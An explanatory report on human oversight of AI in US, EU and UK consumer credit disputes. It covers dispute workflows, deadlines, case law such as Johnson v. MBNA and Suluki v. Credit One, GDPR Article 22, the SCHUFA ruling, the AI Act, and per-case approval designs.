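# Human oversight of AI decisions in consumer credit disputes

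## What a credit dispute is and what has to be decided

A credit dispute is a consumer's claim that a charge, a credit-report entry or a credit decision is wrong. Someone then has to find out whether the consumer is right, correct the record if necessary, and reply. In the United States, federal law sets deadlines for much of this work, and companies automated parts of it more than twenty years ago with fixed rules and standard forms. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do more of it by reading a consumer's letter, comparing it with the account history, and proposing an outcome or carrying it out. The question of human oversight is how much of the decision a person should still make. Lenders publish little about how they settle individual disputes, so public information comes mostly from the law, regulators' documents and companies' accounts of their own products.

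### Three kinds of dispute

A billing error is a mistake on a credit card statement. *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* (Sonbuchner, 2021) gives the example of a merchant that charges a card twice for one purchase. Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, defines the term more broadly. Its definition, in *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, covers unauthorized charges, goods that arrived late or not at all, payments that the lender failed to credit, and arithmetic mistakes. It excludes complaints about the quality of goods that the consumer accepted. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the responsible regulator, publishes the section with its own commentary.

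An inaccurate entry on a credit report is a different kind of mistake from a billing error. Lenders send account data to credit bureaus, which compile it into credit reports. A lender in this role is called a furnisher. A report might show a card payment as 30 days late when the consumer paid on time. The charge and the statement were correct, but the record that other lenders see is false. The Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006) cites a 2004 government survey of consumers' reasons for disputing an entry. The most common reason, at 17 percent, was that the information belonged to someone else, followed by wrong payment histories and wrong late payments at 14 percent each.

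The consumer may also challenge a credit decision. For example, a lender refuses a car loan because its software mistook the applicant's monthly income for her yearly income, and she asks the lender to reconsider. In this kind of dispute, the consumer may contest a fact, as this applicant does, or the lender's judgment of undisputed facts. If the refusal was based on an error in the consumer's credit report, there are two disputes: one to correct the report and one to have the lender reconsider.

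### Which part of the decision is the lender's

A card dispute involves the consumer, the lender that issued the card, the merchant, the merchant's bank and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The lender decides whether a billing error occurred and whether to credit the consumer's account. It may then try to recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback, a reversal of the transaction under the network's rules, which the merchant may contest with evidence. The consumer's claim against the lender does not have to wait for the chargeback to be resolved. Under Regulation Z, the consumer does not have to contact the merchant first, and a lender that credits her account as a correction generally cannot take the money back if contrary evidence turns up after the deadline.

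Responsibility is less clearly divided in disputes about credit reports. The statute makes the bureau responsible for reinvestigating, but the furnisher holds the account history, so the bureau asks the furnisher about most account disputes. Formally the furnisher only answers a question, but in effect its reply often decides the dispute. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) found that Equifax, one of the three largest US bureaus, accepted such replies without any review in the vast majority of disputes. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings.

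A challenge to a credit decision lies with the lender alone. No bureau or network stands between it and the applicant.

### One dispute from intake to notice

The dispute process starts with intake. The consumer with the false late payment disputes the entry with Equifax by mail, by phone or on its website, and attaches a bank statement showing that the payment left her account on the due date.

The bureau next classifies her claim under one or two numeric codes. In 2006 it had twenty-six codes, including "Not his/hers" and "Claims account closed", according to the Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board. Some lenders told the two agencies that 30 to 40 percent of their disputes arrived under catch-all codes, which made the investigation slow and expensive. The furnisher uses the code to determine what to investigate. If the code for her claim amounts to "information inaccurate",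 the furnisher may check her name and balance but not the date of the payment.

According to the CFPB, Equifax settles a limited number of disputes itself under internal rules, for instance when the consumer sends a type of document it accepts as proof. It sends disputes about bankruptcies to a public records vendor. Disputes about card payments go to the furnisher through e-OSCAR, a web-based system that Equifax owns jointly with three other bureaus.

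e-OSCAR carries a form called the Automated Credit Dispute Verification, or ACDV. It holds the consumer's identifying details and supporting documents, the dispute codes, and sometimes a short free-text description. The supporting documents are a later addition. In 2006, one large bureau said it did not typically pass them on, and the industry's trade association doubted that the system could carry them. e-OSCAR routes each form to the right furnisher using subscriber codes, which identify the furnisher to each bureau.

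The furnisher now gathers evidence, mostly from its own files. Wells Fargo told the two agencies it might consult the consumer's name, address and Social Security number, the account number, the payment history, notes by servicing and collection staff, the loan documents, and any record of deferred or modified payments. In the example, the payment history should settle the question unless the lender posted the payment to the wrong account. In that case its records would also be wrong, and the attached bank statement would be the only evidence of the error.

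The furnisher sends its finding back to the bureau as a two-digit code for leaving the entry as it is, changing it or deleting it. If the entry has to change, the furnisher adds the correct data. The form has no room for an account of the investigation, as the CFPB observed, so the bureau cannot tell from the reply whether the research took an hour or a second.

If the furnisher reports an error, the bureau corrects its file and e-OSCAR sends the change to the other bureaus that the furnisher supplies. The furnisher also has to correct its own records, or its next routine update may bring the mistake back. In the 2004 survey, 13 percent of consumers who had an entry removed said that it later reappeared. Finally, the bureau must send the consumer the result and a report based on her revised file, and tell her that she may ask how it checked the entry and may add her own statement.

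She could have written directly to the lender instead of the bureau. The CFPB's rule, *§ 1022.43 Direct disputes*, requires the lender to investigate, answer her within the time a bureau would have had, and send any correction to every bureau that received the wrong data. The lender then handles every stage from intake to notice. The rule has exceptions, including disputes about data from another furnisher and letters written by a credit repair company.

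Industry figures from early 2004 give a rough idea of how these disputes ended. Furnishers had the bureau modify the data in 54 percent of them, confirmed the data in 22 percent and asked for deletion in 18 percent. In the remaining 6 percent, the furnisher did not reply in time and the bureau deleted the entry. These old figures don't measure how many consumers were right, because some modifications were routine updates of data that had been accurate when the lender first reported it.

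### Deadlines

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, part of *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, sets the deadlines for credit-report disputes, and Regulation Z sets those for card billing disputes.

| | Credit-report dispute with a bureau | Billing dispute with a card lender |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's time to object | No fixed limit | 60 days after the lender sends the first statement showing the error |
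| First response | Bureau notifies the furnisher within 5 business days | Lender acknowledges the dispute within 30 days, unless it has already resolved it |
| Finding and correction | 30 days, with up to 15 more if the consumer sends relevant information during that time | Two complete billing cycles, and never more than 90 days |
| Notice of the result | Within 5 business days of finishing | Within the period for the finding |
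| If the company cannot finish | Bureau deletes or modifies what it cannot verify | Lender generally has to credit the disputed amount |

The furnisher has to answer within the bureau's 30 days, so it has less time than the table suggests. The bureau cannot use the 15 extra days once it has found the entry inaccurate or impossible to verify. During a card dispute, the consumer may withhold the disputed amount, and the lender may not try to collect it or report her as delinquent for not paying it.

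In both columns, delay works in the consumer's favor. A lender that misses a deadline may have to give the consumer a credit it did not owe, or the bureau may delete an accurate entry. A lender with more disputes than its staff can handle therefore cannot let the queue grow, which is a large part of the commercial case for automation.

### How many disputes there are

Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). According to the CFPB's order of January 2025, Equifax handles about 765,000 credit-report disputes a month, or roughly nine million a year. These sources give no comparable count of challenges to credit decisions.

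*The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), the CFPB's biennial report to Congress, gives the latest dollar figures for US credit card disputes. Cardholders disputed $9.8 billion in charges in 2024, and lenders removed $5.9 billion from their bills. On general purpose cards, which work at any merchant in the network, 40 percent of disputes concerned a recurring payment that the consumer had canceled, such as a subscription. Another 21 percent concerned services that the consumer never received. Many of these cases depend on one or two documents, such as a cancellation email or a delivery record. The average successful dispute brought the cardholder $197, and for that amount a lender can afford only a few minutes of an employee's time on each case.

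Complaints to the regulator are counted separately from disputes. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's annual figures, puts the total at 6.6 million complaints for 2025, about 5.8 million of them about credit or consumer reporting. A consumer can file both a complaint and a dispute about the same entry, so adding the two totals could count the same entry twice.

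### What AI can do at each stage

At intake, AI can read a letter or call transcript and pull out the account, the date, the amount and what the consumer believes went wrong. It can classify the dispute from her own words instead of making her choose from a short menu on a web form. It can also collect the payment history, summarize the documents, and propose or make a finding. It can then draft the notice and post the credit or send the reply.

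Products for several of these stages are on the market or close to it. In April 2026 Visa announced a tool that summarizes merchants' documents for the lender's analysts, another that uses predictive models to advise the employees who handle disputes, and a platform with AI functions that manages a case from intake to resolution. It is also expanding a pilot of a tool for merchants that writes their replies with generative AI and scores their chance of winning. Merchants' AI may soon write much of the evidence that lenders' AI reviews. Visa's announcement is a sales document and gives no error rates.

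Lenders have been able to receive and answer credit-report disputes through their own software for some time. e-OSCAR's *Data Furnisher API Implementation Guide* explains how this software can fetch disputes with images of the consumer's documents, check a draft reply for invalid values and submit it, without anyone opening the e-OSCAR website. The lender gives the software either a "retriever" role, which can only fetch disputes, or an "initiator" role, which can also submit replies. The guide leaves the step between fetching and submitting to the lender, which may use an employee, an AI system, or a simple rule that confirms the entry whenever the bureau's data match the lender's own.

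The finding is the most obvious stage for human review, but the earlier stages limit what the reviewer can do. An employee who reads only a summary of the evidence will not notice a bank statement missing from it. AI can therefore effectively decide a dispute at the evidence stage, even when a person formally makes the decision.

### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection occurs when a lender turns down a valid dispute. The consumer bears most of the harm. She may pay for a purchase she never made, keep a late payment on her report that could make her next loan more expensive, or go without a loan she qualified for. The mistake also tends to last. Under the rule on direct disputes, a lender that has properly investigated a claim need not investigate substantially the same claim again unless the consumer provides new information. If her first letter contained everything she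 had, a second may not help.

A false acceptance occurs when an invalid dispute is upheld, and who bears the loss varies. In a card dispute, the merchant usually loses the sale if the lender recovers the money through a chargeback; otherwise the lender absorbs the loss. Javelin Strategy & Research, a consultancy, puts the transactions that cardholders disputed and that went back to merchants in 2025 at $34 billion, though that sum includes valid claims. When an accurate record of a late payment is removed from a credit report, later lenders who misjudge the risk bear the cost. A lender that wrongly reverses a refusal takes on a loan that may fail, and the borrower takes on a debt she may be unable to pay.

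A single accuracy figure doesn't show who bears the losses from wrong decisions. Two AI systems that each get 5 disputes in 100 wrong have the same error rate, but if one rejects five valid claims, five consumers lose money, while if the other upholds five invalid claims, the losses fall mostly on merchants and lenders.

Regulation Z also treats accepting and rejecting a claim differently. A lender may credit a card account as the consumer asks without investigating, but it must conduct a reasonable investigation before rejecting the claim. Automatically approving small claims is therefore legally much simpler than automatically refusing them, regardless of how many invalid claims are approved.

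Outcome statistics cannot show whether disputes were decided correctly. The CFPB found that holders of general purpose cards got back 66 percent of the money they disputed in 2024, while holders of private label cards, which mostly work at a single retailer, got back 23 percent. On general purpose cards, the share rose from 56 percent for consumers with subprime credit scores to 69 percent for those with the highest scores. This gap between score groups could arise because more valid claims from lower-scoring consumers are wrongly rejected, because those consumers file different kinds of claims, or because their documents are weaker. To find out which, someone has to carefully decide a sample of the cases again.

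### Three modes of oversight

Under per-case approval, AI proposes an outcome and a person must approve or change it before it takes effect. In the late-payment example, AI would compare the bank statement with the payment history and propose deleting the late mark. An employee would then send the reply to the bureau or change it first. Even the simplest dispute takes some staff time. An approval on file proves that someone clicked, but not that they opened the bank statement.

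Under bounded autonomy, AI decides disputes alone in pre-approved categories and passes the rest to a person. A lender might let AI credit a duplicate charge under $50 when the same merchant billed the same amount twice within a minute, and send every claim of identity theft to its staff. People exercise their judgment in advance, when they define the categories and set the limits. The arrangement depends heavily on correct classification, because if AI mistakes a claim of identity theft for a duplicate charge, the claim never reaches an employee.

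With fully automated outcomes, disputes in every category close without a person deciding them. Closing a dispute without a person does not require AI. TransUnion, another of the three largest bureaus, told the Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board two decades ago that it automatically deleted a disputed entry if the furnisher had not replied within 28 days. AI extends the practice from cases settled by a deadline to cases that depend on documents and conflicting accounts. Bounded autonomy also closes disputes without a person, but only in categories the lender has approved, and staff handle the rest.

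One lender may use all three modes. It might have staff approve every reconsidered loan application, let AI refund small duplicate charges, and answer the bureaus' forms by automatic matching. A single dispute can also involve more than one mode, because the lender controls only its own part of the process. An employee may carefully approve the reply about the late payment, but the bureau's software may then update the file without anyone reading the reply, so that employee is the only person who has weighed the consumer's evidence.

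## What the law requires of a human reviewer

US federal law requires lenders to investigate most disputes reasonably, but it does not require a person to do the investigating. Data protection laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom restrict significant decisions made without real human involvement, whether or not anyone has disputed them. A US lender therefore has to show that its investigation was reasonable, while a lender in the EU or UK may also have to show that a person took part in the decision. This section draws on statutes, regulations and judgments. The US judgments all concern human investigators, so applying them to AI requires inference.

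### The duty to investigate in US credit reporting

When a credit bureau forwards a dispute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the furnisher to investigate, review all relevant information the bureau supplied, and report the result. The Act places this duty on "the person" that furnished the data, but it defines "person" to include corporations and does not require an employee to read the file.

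The Act also does not use the word "reasonable" for the furnisher's investigation; courts added it. The leading opinion is *Johnson v. MBNA America Bank, NA* (2004), which Chief Judge Wilkins wrote for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three other states. After Linda Johnson's husband filed for bankruptcy, MBNA told her that she owed the balance of about $17,000 on his MasterCard. She replied that she had only been an authorized user, which would mean that she owed nothing. She disputed the debt with the three large bureaus. Two of them sent MBNA forms that stated her claim clearly, but the form from Equifax mentioned only a dispute about the balance.

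MBNA's agents opened the bank's computerized customer file, confirmed that the name and address matched those on the forms, and noted a code that listed Johnson as the sole responsible party. They then told the bureaus that the debt was hers. They testified that they never consulted underlying documents such as account applications. A jury awarded Johnson $90,300, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

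MBNA argued that the Act required only a brief look at its own records. Wilkins disagreed, reasoning that an investigation ordinarily means a detailed inquiry and that Congress was unlikely to have created a system for correcting errors that allowed superficial checks. Johnson claimed that the bank's file was wrong, so comparing the form with that same file could show only that the bank had reported what the file contained. The bank lost even though human agents had done all of this work.

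MBNA also argued that a longer search would have been pointless, because it discarded applications after five years. The court answered that the agents could at least have told the bureaus that they could not conclusively verify the debt. The bureaus would then have had to delete or modify the entry. An AI system for these disputes therefore needs to be able to report that evidence is missing, as well as confirm or correct an entry.

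The court approved a test that weighs the cost of checking a disputed item against the possible harm to the consumer. Lenders that use AI could face a stricter standard under this test. If software can find and read an old application in seconds, checking it costs very little, and a lender will struggle to justify not checking it.

### What Suluki v. Credit One Bank decided

The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, considered a more elaborate investigation in *Suluki v. Credit One Bank, NA* (Judge Chin, 2025), a case about identity theft within a family. Khalilah Suluki told the bank that her mother had opened a card in her name without permission. Her mother told the bank that they had opened it together so that Suluki could build a credit history. The bureaus sent Credit One six dispute forms. The bank's practice was to investigate the first dispute fully and rely on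 that result for any identical disputes within 30 days.

John Perry, a fraud specialist at the bank, handled Suluki's November 2019 dispute. He read the dispute code and her letter, and matched her Social Security number to the account. He then checked a score used to predict fraud, which was zero, and found two warning flags on the application. The bank's procedure called for an especially careful investigation only when there were more than three. The phone number and email address also appeared on her sister's account, which was in good standing. The payment history showed regular payments, which in Perry's experience were highly unusual in identity theft. He also searched LexisNexis, an outside database, and found that Suluki had been connected to the address and phone number since before the account was opened. Bank policy required at least two strong links between a consumer and an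 account before the bank could hold the consumer responsible for it.

Credit One won on a narrow ground. The court held that no reasonable investigation would have led the bank to a different conclusion, so a poor one could not have caused Suluki's loss. This makes it harder for consumers to sue over a careless process that reached a defensible result. Because the court did not decide whether the bank's investigation was reasonable, the ruling does not endorse Perry's procedure as a model for other lenders.

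It also leaves open how far a lender may rely on matching personal details. Suluki pointed to *Wood v. Credit One Bank*, where in 2017 a federal trial court in Virginia found it unreasonable for the same bank simply to match a consumer's identifiers with those on the account. The trial judge thought this check especially weak when the suspected thief was a relative, who might well know the consumer's birth date and Social Security number. Chin held that one trial court's ruling was not authoritative enough to make the bank's later conduct willful, which would have exposed it to punitive damages, but he did not hold that the Virginia court was wrong.

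Software could carry out almost every step Perry took, since most of them were database searches and comparisons with a threshold. Chin described a reasonable procedure in terms of the "reasonably prudent person", which is a familiar legal standard of care and not a rule about whom a bank must employ. But no database could show whether Suluki had agreed to the account, because mother and daughter contradicted each other.

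The CFPB (2023) and the Federal Trade Commission had argued in a joint brief supporting Suluki that a furnisher must delete whatever it cannot verify. The court replied that Credit One had gathered enough evidence to verify the account. The disagreement matters for automation because it concerns how to handle doubtful entries. The agencies think a furnisher should delete them, but after *Suluki*, a furnisher in the Second Circuit can confirm an entry on fairly strong circumstantial evidence.

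### Where matching becomes expensive, and where the duty ends

*Fair Credit Reporting Act Disputes* (Gansborg, 2026), written for auto lenders, describes two jury verdicts that show the cost of shallow checking. In one, *Ramones v. AR Resources*, a debt collector kept attributing 19 medical debts to a man whose father owed them, although the two had different identifying details. The collector did not review the message fields containing the man's explanation. The jury awarded $80,000 for the harm and $700,000 in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $475,000.

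In *Daugherty v. Ocwen Loan Servicing*, a mortgage company received 23 requests over 17 months about the same account and processed each separately. It kept replying as though the consumer had questioned whether the account was his, when the dispute code showed that he was challenging its status and payment history. The jury awarded him $6,128.39 in compensatory damages and $2.5 million in punitive damages, which the appeals court cut to $600,000. An AI system could avoid both companies' mistakes if it read the free text and the earlier disputes, but it would repeat them faster if it processed only the codes on one form at a time.

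Furnishers don't have to resolve every dispute, however. In *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (2025), a debt collector had confirmed a disputed debt to a landlord merely because the landlord affirmed it, according to a case summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The trial court dismissed the consumer's suit because the dispute was a legal one, but the Fourth Circuit revived it. The court held that a legal dispute can still trigger the duty to investigate if the alleged error is "objectively and readily verifiable", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Issues Ruling on Furnishers' Duty to Investigate Legal Disputes* (2025).

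*Reasonable Reinvestigation, Not Legal Adjudication* (Sarvadi, 2026), a survey written from the industry's side, gives examples of where courts draw this line. The amount owed and the date of a payment are verifiable facts. Allegations of fraud that depend on who is telling the truth, and unsettled questions of law, generally belong in court. The survey also cites *Johnson v. Freedom Mortgage*, a 2026 appeals decision under which a vague description of the dispute may justify a more limited investigation. Conflicting testimony matters most in the disputes that belong in court. Lenders face little liability for how they handle these disputes and might be tempted to automate them all, but a low risk of being sued is not evidence that AI will decide them correctly.

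A consumer's rights also depend on where she sends her dispute. Under the Act, she can sue a furnisher over its handling of the dispute only if a bureau has sent it notice, as Chin explains. If she writes only to her lender, the CFPB's rule on direct disputes still requires the lender to investigate reasonably, but she has to rely on public authorities to enforce it.

### Card disputes and refused applications

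The CFPB's Regulation Z requires "the creditor" to investigate reasonably before rejecting a billing dispute, and it does not mention a human reviewer. The agency's official commentary, *Comment for 1026.13*, gives more detail than the Fair Credit Reporting Act about what an investigation may involve. AI could do much of what it suggests for an unauthorized charge, which includes comparing the purchase with the consumer's usual spending, looking at where the goods went, comparing signatures, and asking what the consumer knows about the person who used the card.

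For some disputes, the commentary also specifies what the lender must establish. If the consumer complains that goods never arrived, the lender may not reject the claim until it has determined that the merchant delivered, mailed or sent them as agreed. A persuasive letter from the merchant is not enough unless it supports that finding. This requirement is useful to build into an AI system because an employee can check whether a proposed rejection identifies the proof of delivery.

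The commentary also forbids a lender to "automatically deny" a claim solely because the consumer did not provide an affidavit or a police report. The rule applies to an employee who rejects every incomplete file as well as to software that does so. The consumer's failure to respond may justify ending the investigation if the lender has no other knowledge of facts that confirm the error, so the lender has to consider what else it knows before it closes the case. A lender that ignores the required procedures may forfeit the disputed amount.

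The law gives weaker protection to an applicant who challenges a credit decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, but not to have a person reconsider it. Even if she gets a false entry on her credit report corrected, the lender does not have to approve the loan.

### Whether the CFPB's dispute guidance still stands

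The CFPB has withdrawn both of its best-known guidance documents on credit-report disputes. In its *Bulletin re: the FCRA's requirement to investigate disputes* (2013), the agency reminded furnishers to review all the relevant information that bureaus sent them. In Circular 2022-07, *Reasonable investigation of consumer reporting disputes* (2022), it warned companies against demanding their own forms or extra documents before investigating. It added that a bureau that withheld images of evidence such as bank statements would find it difficult to prove that it had passed on all relevant information.

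The agency withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with a 2014 bulletin on furnishers' investigations and dozens of documents on other subjects. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said that it should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. A year later, Representative Maxine Waters proposed restoring some of the agency's guidance by statute in the *GUIDANCE Act of 2026*.

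The withdrawal has less legal effect than the list of documents suggests. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes that the underlying statutes, regulations and official interpretations are unchanged, and expects courts to keep using the withdrawn documents where they find the reasoning persuasive (NCLC, 2025). The duty to review all relevant information comes from the Act itself, and the commentary on Regulation Z is an official interpretation, so the withdrawal left both unchanged. Neither withdrawn document required a human reviewer.

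The law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the CFPB largely suspended new rulemaking and enforcement on credit reporting in 2025, despite record complaints. States and consumers can still sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so for now a jury is more likely than the CFPB to judge a lender's investigations.

### European Union: decisions that no person takes

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in principle prohibits a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The prohibition applies unless the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or she has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let her obtain human intervention, express her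 point of view, and contest the decision.

Whether closing a dispute has a "similarly significant" effect depends on the outcome. Refunding a duplicate charge of €15 gives the consumer what she asked for. Refusing a fraud claim for €3,000, or leaving a false default on her credit record, could well qualify. The Regulation sets no amount, so a lender has to decide which outcomes qualify and defend that decision.

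In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, said in its guidelines on automated decisions that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who approves proposals without examining the case would not meet this standard.

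The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to credit scoring in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. A lender had refused a consumer a loan after SCHUFA supplied a negative score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bureau could disclaim the decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not produced.

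The same reasoning could apply when a dispute passes between companies. If a lender uses AI to confirm a disputed entry to a credit bureau, and the bureau almost always accepts such answers, the AI's output may be the real decision. It is less clear how the ruling applies within a single lender, where an employee approves the proposals of the lender's own system. The lender is then responsible for both steps, so the gap that concerned the court does not arise. A regulator could instead ask whether the employee decided anything. An employee who almost always follows the AI may still be exercising judgment if the AI is almost always right, and the court gave no percentage for distinguishing this from automatic approval.

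### The right to a person in consumer lending

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives loan applicants a more specific right to request human intervention when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give their point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the credit decision. National laws that implement the directive must apply from November 20, 2026.

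The Directive's "involves" covers more than the GDPR's "based solely on", so a lender cannot avoid the Directive by having an employee sign off the original refusal. The applicant whose monthly income the software mistook for her yearly income could ask for an explanation, point out the mistake and have the decision reviewed. The lender may still refuse her for another reason. The right concerns creditworthiness, so it does not help a consumer who disputes a charge on her card.

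### Whether the AI Act covers disputes

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems used for certain purposes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require them to approve each credit decision, so a company could let AI decide alone, with trained staff monitoring it, and still comply.

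These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For credit and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the duties now begin on December 2, 2027.

Most dispute handling probably falls outside the high-risk category. The relevant entry in Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish her credit score, and deciding whether a shop charged a card twice involves neither. A system that investigates unauthorized charges may also fall under the Act's exception for detecting financial fraud. Reconsidering a refused loan is different, because a system that recalculates whether the applicant can repay is evaluating her creditworthiness again.

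Disputes about credit records are harder to classify. Checking whether a payment arrived on time establishes a past fact, but the answer may change the consumer's score. The better reading is that correcting an input is distinct from calculating the score, at least if separate systems do each. A bureau that used one system for both would have a much weaker argument for that distinction.

### United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement

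The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

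Under the new rules, a lender no longer needs one of the three narrow exceptions for most significant automated decisions, so full automation is easier to justify than in the EU. The stricter regime now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. The lender must still tell the consumer about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks, and allow her to contest the outcome, so someone with the power to change the result has to be available afterward.

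The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explained the practical test in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023). Reviewers should actively check the AI's recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They need real influence over the decision, including the authority to go against the AI, and they should weigh all the available information and factors the system did not consider. In the late-payment dispute, that would mean reading the consumer's bank statement as well as the AI's summary of it. This guidance predates the 2025 Act, and the regulator has since committed to producing new guidance on automated decisions. A lender should use the older text as a guide to what a real review involves and check the newer material for how the regulator interprets the statutory definition.

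A separate set of rules applies once a dispute becomes a complaint. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK lenders, defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. A first query about a charge may not qualify, but an objection to the lender's refusal usually will. The lender must then investigate "competently, diligently and impartially", assess the complaint fairly, and explain its conclusion. A senior individual must oversee compliance with these rules but need not oversee every case.

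The FCA's rules do not require a person to carry out the investigation. But a lender would find it hard to show that it had been impartial if it let the same AI system reconsider its own refusal using the same evidence. A consumer who is still dissatisfied can generally take her case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which reaches its own decision. If she does, she may get an independent human review even if her lender never provided one.

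### The three modes compared

| | United States (federal law) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Per-case approval** | Allowed. Approval by a person does not make a poor investigation reasonable. | Outside Article 22 if the reviewer really decides. **Unsettled:** whether *SCHUFA* reaches an employee who almost always follows the lender's own AI. | Outside the rules on automated decisions if the involvement is meaningful. **Unsettled:** how much checking is enough. |
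| **Bounded autonomy** | Allowed, but rejecting a billing or credit-report dispute requires a reasonable investigation. **Unsettled:** when AI's work alone meets that standard. | Significant decisions need an Article 22 exception and safeguards. **Unsettled:** which dispute outcomes are significant. | Generally allowed with safeguards for significant decisions. **Unsettled:** which dispute outcomes are significant. |
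| **Fully automated outcome** | Same investigation standard, with no general right to a human reviewer. **Unsettled:** whether AI can reasonably resolve conflicting accounts. | Same Article 22 limits. Consumers can request human review of credit assessments from November 2026. **Unsettled:** whether the AI Act covers credit-record disputes. | Human intervention must be available for significant decisions. **Unsettled:** whether AI alone can investigate a complaint impartially. |

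## AI proposes and a person approves each case

Under per-case approval, the AI's proposal in a dispute takes effect only if a person agrees. Whether this reduces wrong outcomes depends on how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes and how often they change correct proposals. The companies that publicly describe such systems report neither figure. Most of the evidence on how approval works in practice comes from vendors and the trade press, and academic research on reviewers in consumer lending covers loan applications, not disputes.

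### One case from evidence to sign-off

Shew's *How to automate disputes with AI* describes a full workflow for card disputes. She works for Gradient Labs, which sells such a system, so her account shows how the vendor intends it to work.

Suppose a consumer disputes a $60 gym fee because she had already canceled her membership. The AI reads her message, the transaction record and anything she attached. It assigns the dispute to a reason code, one of the categories that Visa and Mastercard accept as grounds for a chargeback, and searches her account for earlier claims. It then compares her documents with what the network requires for that code. If her screenshot of the cancellation email doesn't show a date, the AI prompts her for one that does and resumes when she replies.

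Once the evidence is complete, the AI applies the lender's own decision rules and recommends accepting or rejecting the claim. A specialist can approve the recommendation, override it, or send the case back for more evidence. The last option matters because without it, a specialist with an undated screenshot would have to either reject a claim that may be valid or accept one that nobody has proved. After approval, the AI files the chargeback and tells the consumer the result.

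The lender's screen design determines what the reviewer sees. The screen might show only the recommended outcome and a paragraph of reasons, or also the email, the gym's terms and a list of missing items. With only the paragraph, the reviewer can judge whether the reasons sound sensible but not whether they match the email.

Shew advises lenders to log every decision, piece of evidence and automated compliance check. Such a log can establish what the AI examined, but the lender would also have to record which documents the reviewer opened, what the reviewer changed and why, to establish what the reviewer examined. The lender should also keep the AI's original proposal rather than overwrite it with the final outcome. Otherwise it can't calculate its override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change.

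Reason codes can also direct the reviewer to the wrong question, because under Regulation Z the consumer's claim does not depend on the chargeback. Evidence too weak to win a chargeback may still be enough to support the consumer's claim. An AI system that checks only the network's rules could recommend rejecting that claim, and a reviewer who checks the same rules would agree. Shew says that Gradient Labs' product has controls for Regulation Z and British consumer law, but she gives no figures on how well they work. She also recommends a warning about weak cases before the lender files a chargeback. This helps the lender win a larger share of the chargebacks it files, but does little for a consumer whose valid claim the AI proposes to reject.

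### Summarizing the evidence or recommending an outcome

Some AI tools only summarize the evidence and leave the decision to the employee. For the gym fee, such a tool might report that the consumer sent a cancellation email on March 3 and that the gym charged her on March 10. A tool that recommends would add that the lender should accept the claim, so the employee would see an answer before forming one. Only the second arrangement is per-case approval in the strict sense, because a summary contains no outcome to approve. The mistakes in a summary are omissions and misreadings.

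BMO, a Canadian bank, clearly divides the work between AI and people in commercial lending, a different line of business from consumer credit. According to BMO's *Team augmentation*, a tool called Aura drafts commentary on credit applications from businesses, and underwriters review the drafts and make the final decisions.

On November 6, 2026, BMO announced AI Agent Assist, which its employees use to help clients with credit card transaction problems, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026). "Agentic" software can carry out several steps toward a goal instead of giving a single answer. BMO's executives promoted the bank's work on card servicing again when they presented quarterly results on December 2, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026). Because employees operate the tool, a person stands between the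 AI and the client, but the description doesn't show how much that person decides. It would fit either a tool that looks up an unfamiliar merchant's name or one that proposes a refund.

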